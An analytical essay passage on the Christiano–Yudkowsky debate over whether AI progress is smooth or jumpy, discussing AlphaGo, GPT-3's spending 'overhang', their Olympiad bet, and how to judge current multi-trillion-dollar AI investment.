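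They disagreed about AlphaGo in a similar way. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. By 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate. After allowing for faster hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences, he judged that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. He thought this was possible because so few people had worked on Go. Individual programmers had held the records until DeepMind put a large team on the problem.

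Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, used this reasoning before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he recalls betting on AlphaGo, largely because DeepMind had increased spending on Go so much. Yudkowsky recalls that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance and that he did not disagree. Both were speaking five years later, but if their memories are accurate, Shulman, the gradualist, made the better forecast on one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples.

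Much of the argument was about who was entitled to claim such successes. Yudkowsky told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 after the fact was not enough, because people can always draw a straight line through past results "once they know which graph to draw". Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3, although there is little dated public evidence for that. Christiano thought the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky, who kept saying that events had proved him right without having predicted them. Christiano offered to bet on any question Yudkowsky liked, partly to correct for his own hindsight bias. Without bets, he wrote, in five years they would both still be saying "in hindsight this looks like evidence for my view".

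Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet because both expected current trends to continue for a while, and the jump Yudkowsky predicted would come only at the end. They eventually settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, while Christiano gave it 4% and later 8%. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Using Christiano's revised figure, the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one. That is modest evidence from a single question, and both of them had thought the outcome unlikely. It also provides little evidence about sudden jumps, and Alexander admitted he had not worked out how the bet related to the main dispute.

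Now that the five years are up, two of Christiano's other guesses look too cautious about AI or too confident in competition. He thought that annual income from coding tools like OpenAI's Codex might quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double each year, which gives at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was by itself earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much, so almost any outcome would have fit his view.

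Christiano also expected rivals to push down the high prices that Nvidia charges for AI chips. Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Everyone in the industry could see that profit and had reason to compete for it. Competition can therefore take years to remove a visible gain, even in a heavily funded field.

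### Gwern's account: small budgets and disbelief

Gwern wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 had been possible because of an "overhang", a potential gain that builds up when the resources for it exist but nobody uses them. Companies had plenty of computing power, but their computer scientists were used to small research budgets, so a single project could get far ahead by spending what was normal in other fields. He thought GPT-3 had used up this overhang and that going much further would need far larger budgets, though these would still be small compared with the cost of a failed drug or a particle collider.

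The costs of OpenAI's models show how much room there was for spending to grow. Training GPT-1 cost less than $7,000 at Microsoft's listed price, and training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, so spending on a single model rose roughly 700-fold in two years. A field can make only a few such jumps before it runs out of money, since another would bring the cost to about $3.5 billion, and one more to about $2.5 trillion.

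In 2020 Gwern also offered an explanation for why OpenAI bet on scaling before its rivals did. Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, wanted results it could soon put into products, he wrote. DeepMind thought it would have to reproduce the brain's abilities part by part, and Google's money let it be patient. OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could not have won by DeepMind's methods, so it chose scaling. On this account, OpenAI did not need better judgment than its rivals to try scaling, because a laboratory that expects to lose by the usual methods has more reason to take a risk.

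By 2021 no company had announced a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and Gwern concluded too quickly from this that nobody in charge at the large companies truly believed in scaling. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020 but did not announce it for another year. Gwern later wrote that both Google laboratories had moved "enormously towards scaling" since GPT-3.

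The companies also had a good reason not to build the model he was waiting for, even if they didn't know it yet. DeepMind's Chinchilla results later showed that GPT-3 was already too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would have wasted much of the money spent on it unless the developer also had vastly more text, so some of the companies' apparent timidity in 2021 saved them money.

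### What an unused gain would prove

Whether GPT-3 counts against investors, against smooth progress or against both depends on what people could have known before it.

| Returns to scaling before GPT-3 | Did investors make a mistake? | Could AI still jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable, but investors ignored them | Yes | Yes, when somebody finally acts |
| Not knowable | No | Yes, and it surprises everyone |
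| Known to a few people who couldn't convince the rest | Not if they never saw good evidence | Yes, if those few find the money |

If investors ignored returns they could have known about, the market failed. Christiano's argument would then fail too, because it assumes that somebody takes every visible gain. But a firm that chose not to invest because competitors would have captured most of the benefit made no mistake, even if society lost out.

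If nobody could have known, investors behaved sensibly. People who defend the investors of 2018 by blaming hindsight bias usually have this in mind, and they may be right. However, their defence does nothing to show that progress is smooth, because competition removes only the gains that people can see. In fact, it implies that sensible investors should sometimes be astonished. An investment with cost *c*, payoff *v* and chance of success *p* breaks even when *p* = *c*/*v*, so if it is only just worth making and then succeeds, it returns:

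$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{1}{p}$$

To break even on average, a project with an 80% chance of success must return 1.25 times its cost when it succeeds, and one with a 2% chance must return 50 times its cost. Investors who fund everything worth funding will therefore see a few projects pay off enormously with little warning, and the least expected successes will have the largest returns relative to their cost. Christiano said in the chat that he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return on a project chosen because it worked. A break-even bet with a 10% chance of success returns ten times its cost when it succeeds, and language models in 2018 may well have looked less likely to succeed than that.

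The last possibility is that a few people knew and couldn't persuade anyone else. Yudkowsky compared such knowledge to what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", things that somebody could find out but most people don't believe. In that case the failure was in passing on the evidence. To show this, a historian would need to find evidence that was available to OpenAI and would have convinced a reasonable outsider. Sutskever's confidence in 2017 isn't enough, and OpenAI's success at Dota that year was poor evidence about language models.

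OpenAI published better evidence with GPT-2 in February 2019 and the scaling laws in January 2020. Microsoft announced its investment a little over five months after GPT-2, and DeepMind finished Gopher within a year of the scaling laws. Once good evidence existed, it seems to have convinced some wealthy companies within months. If people at OpenAI had a secret before 2019, it was probably a well-founded hunch that they had not yet tested.

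### The reply that small fields are different

A jump is possible in every row of the table, so gradualists can't defend their view just by taking a position on what investors knew. They can instead argue that GPT-3 was not much of a jump, or that such jumps become rarer as a field grows.

Matthew Barnett took the first approach in a comment that Alexander quotes. He showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern repeated his objection that such a graph can't show when useful abilities will appear, and added that the trend's continuation was itself new information. Each method improves quickly for a while and then levels off, so a long trend continues only if someone keeps finding new methods before the old ones level off. Before GPT-3, many researchers had expected simple scaling to stop working, and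 learning that it hadn't was very valuable.

Gwern's point explains why GPT-3 deserved attention, but it doesn't refute Barnett's, since a result can be important and still lie on the trend. Which description matters more depends on what a person is worried about. A smooth graph of loss is little help in predicting when AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack. Christiano therefore offered to forecast money and test scores instead, which he also expected to change fairly smoothly.

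The argument about the size of the field is stronger. Christiano thinks large improvements, like DeepMind's in Go, are easier to make where people have spent little. Once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars, its researchers have already found the easy improvements, and no newcomer can quietly outspend everyone. Shulman added that smooth progress doesn't require perfect investors, and he listed the failure to rush into scaling neural networks among the ordinary "screwups" of history. Past growth figures already reflect such mistakes, so a forecast that extends those figures allows for them.

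This reply makes GPT-3 much less useful as a guide to the future. A 700-fold increase in spending on a single model was possible only because the starting point was so low. But jumps can have other causes. Shulman said he would doubt his view if the loss curves for programming or difficult mathematics broke sharply because of one discovery much more important than the Transformer, rather than more spending.

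The nearest candidate so far is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored about six times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics. OpenAI introduced it in September 2024, when the industry was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year. It doesn't quite meet Shulman's condition, because the leap was in a test score rather than in loss, and training it to reason took extra compute. Still, it shows that heavy funding doesn't prevent sudden improvements in a particular ability.

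Heavy funding did prevent a long lead. Four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and described how the model was trained. For most purposes a four-month lead is small, and gradualists can fairly count this episode in their favour. But Yudkowsky fears an AI that improves itself so quickly that even a lead of less than four months would be decisive, and the history of o1 doesn't show whether that is possible.

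### Judging today's spending by the same standard

Large technology companies are now investing heavily in AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total includes leases that run for up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

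Christiano foresaw this better than Yudkowsky. In the 2021 chat, he guessed that the world would spend roughly $10 trillion on the way to AI that transforms the economy. Yudkowsky said he would begin to be surprised if a project to build human-level AI cost more than a chip factory, and that spending above $50 billion on one would be weak evidence for Christiano's view.

People will say that the companies' investment in AI was obviously wise if profits are enormous, or that the companies should have known better if profits disappoint. Both judgments would be outcome bias. A fair judgment has to start from what the companies could reasonably have expected in 2026.

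Suppose the five companies spend the whole $3 trillion at once on AI equipment that lasts ten years, and require a return of 10% a year. They would need to earn about $490 billion a year after running costs. If they think there is a 60% chance of strong demand, and that the equipment will otherwise earn nothing, they would need to earn about $810 billion a year when demand is strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue at a rate of about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, though the five companies also earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services. If the companies had good reasons to expect more than $810 billion a year from strong demand, investing was a good decision, even with a 40% chance of losing money.

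The evidence for such an estimate is better than it was in 2018, because the companies can see how much customers use AI and what they pay for it. A board that relied on those figures had a better basis for its decision than one that mainly feared being left behind. Fear of a competitor can be a sound reason to invest, as it probably was for Microsoft in 2019, but it becomes dangerous when every company acts on it. If each of the five companies expects to win 40% of the market, their plans add up to twice the market, so some of them must be wrong however well AI works.

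It also matters how much of the spending a company can still cancel. A company that can cut its chip order next year keeps the option value that made a pilot so attractive in 2018, while one that signs a 30-year lease gives most of it up. The same $3 trillion is a much better bet if the companies can stop after the first third than if they have to pay for everything. They also need to be able to survive a bad result. The Next Web notes that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Both are still very profitable, but they have less room for error than when they could pay for their experiments out of spare cash.

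Outsiders can't see most of this because the companies don't publish their internal forecasts. A board could make its decision much easier to judge by recording now how much AI revenue it expects by 2028 and how large a shortfall would make it stop building. If revenue then fell short by that much and the board had no new evidence, continuing to build would be a bad decision even if demand later recovered and the data centres became very profitable.
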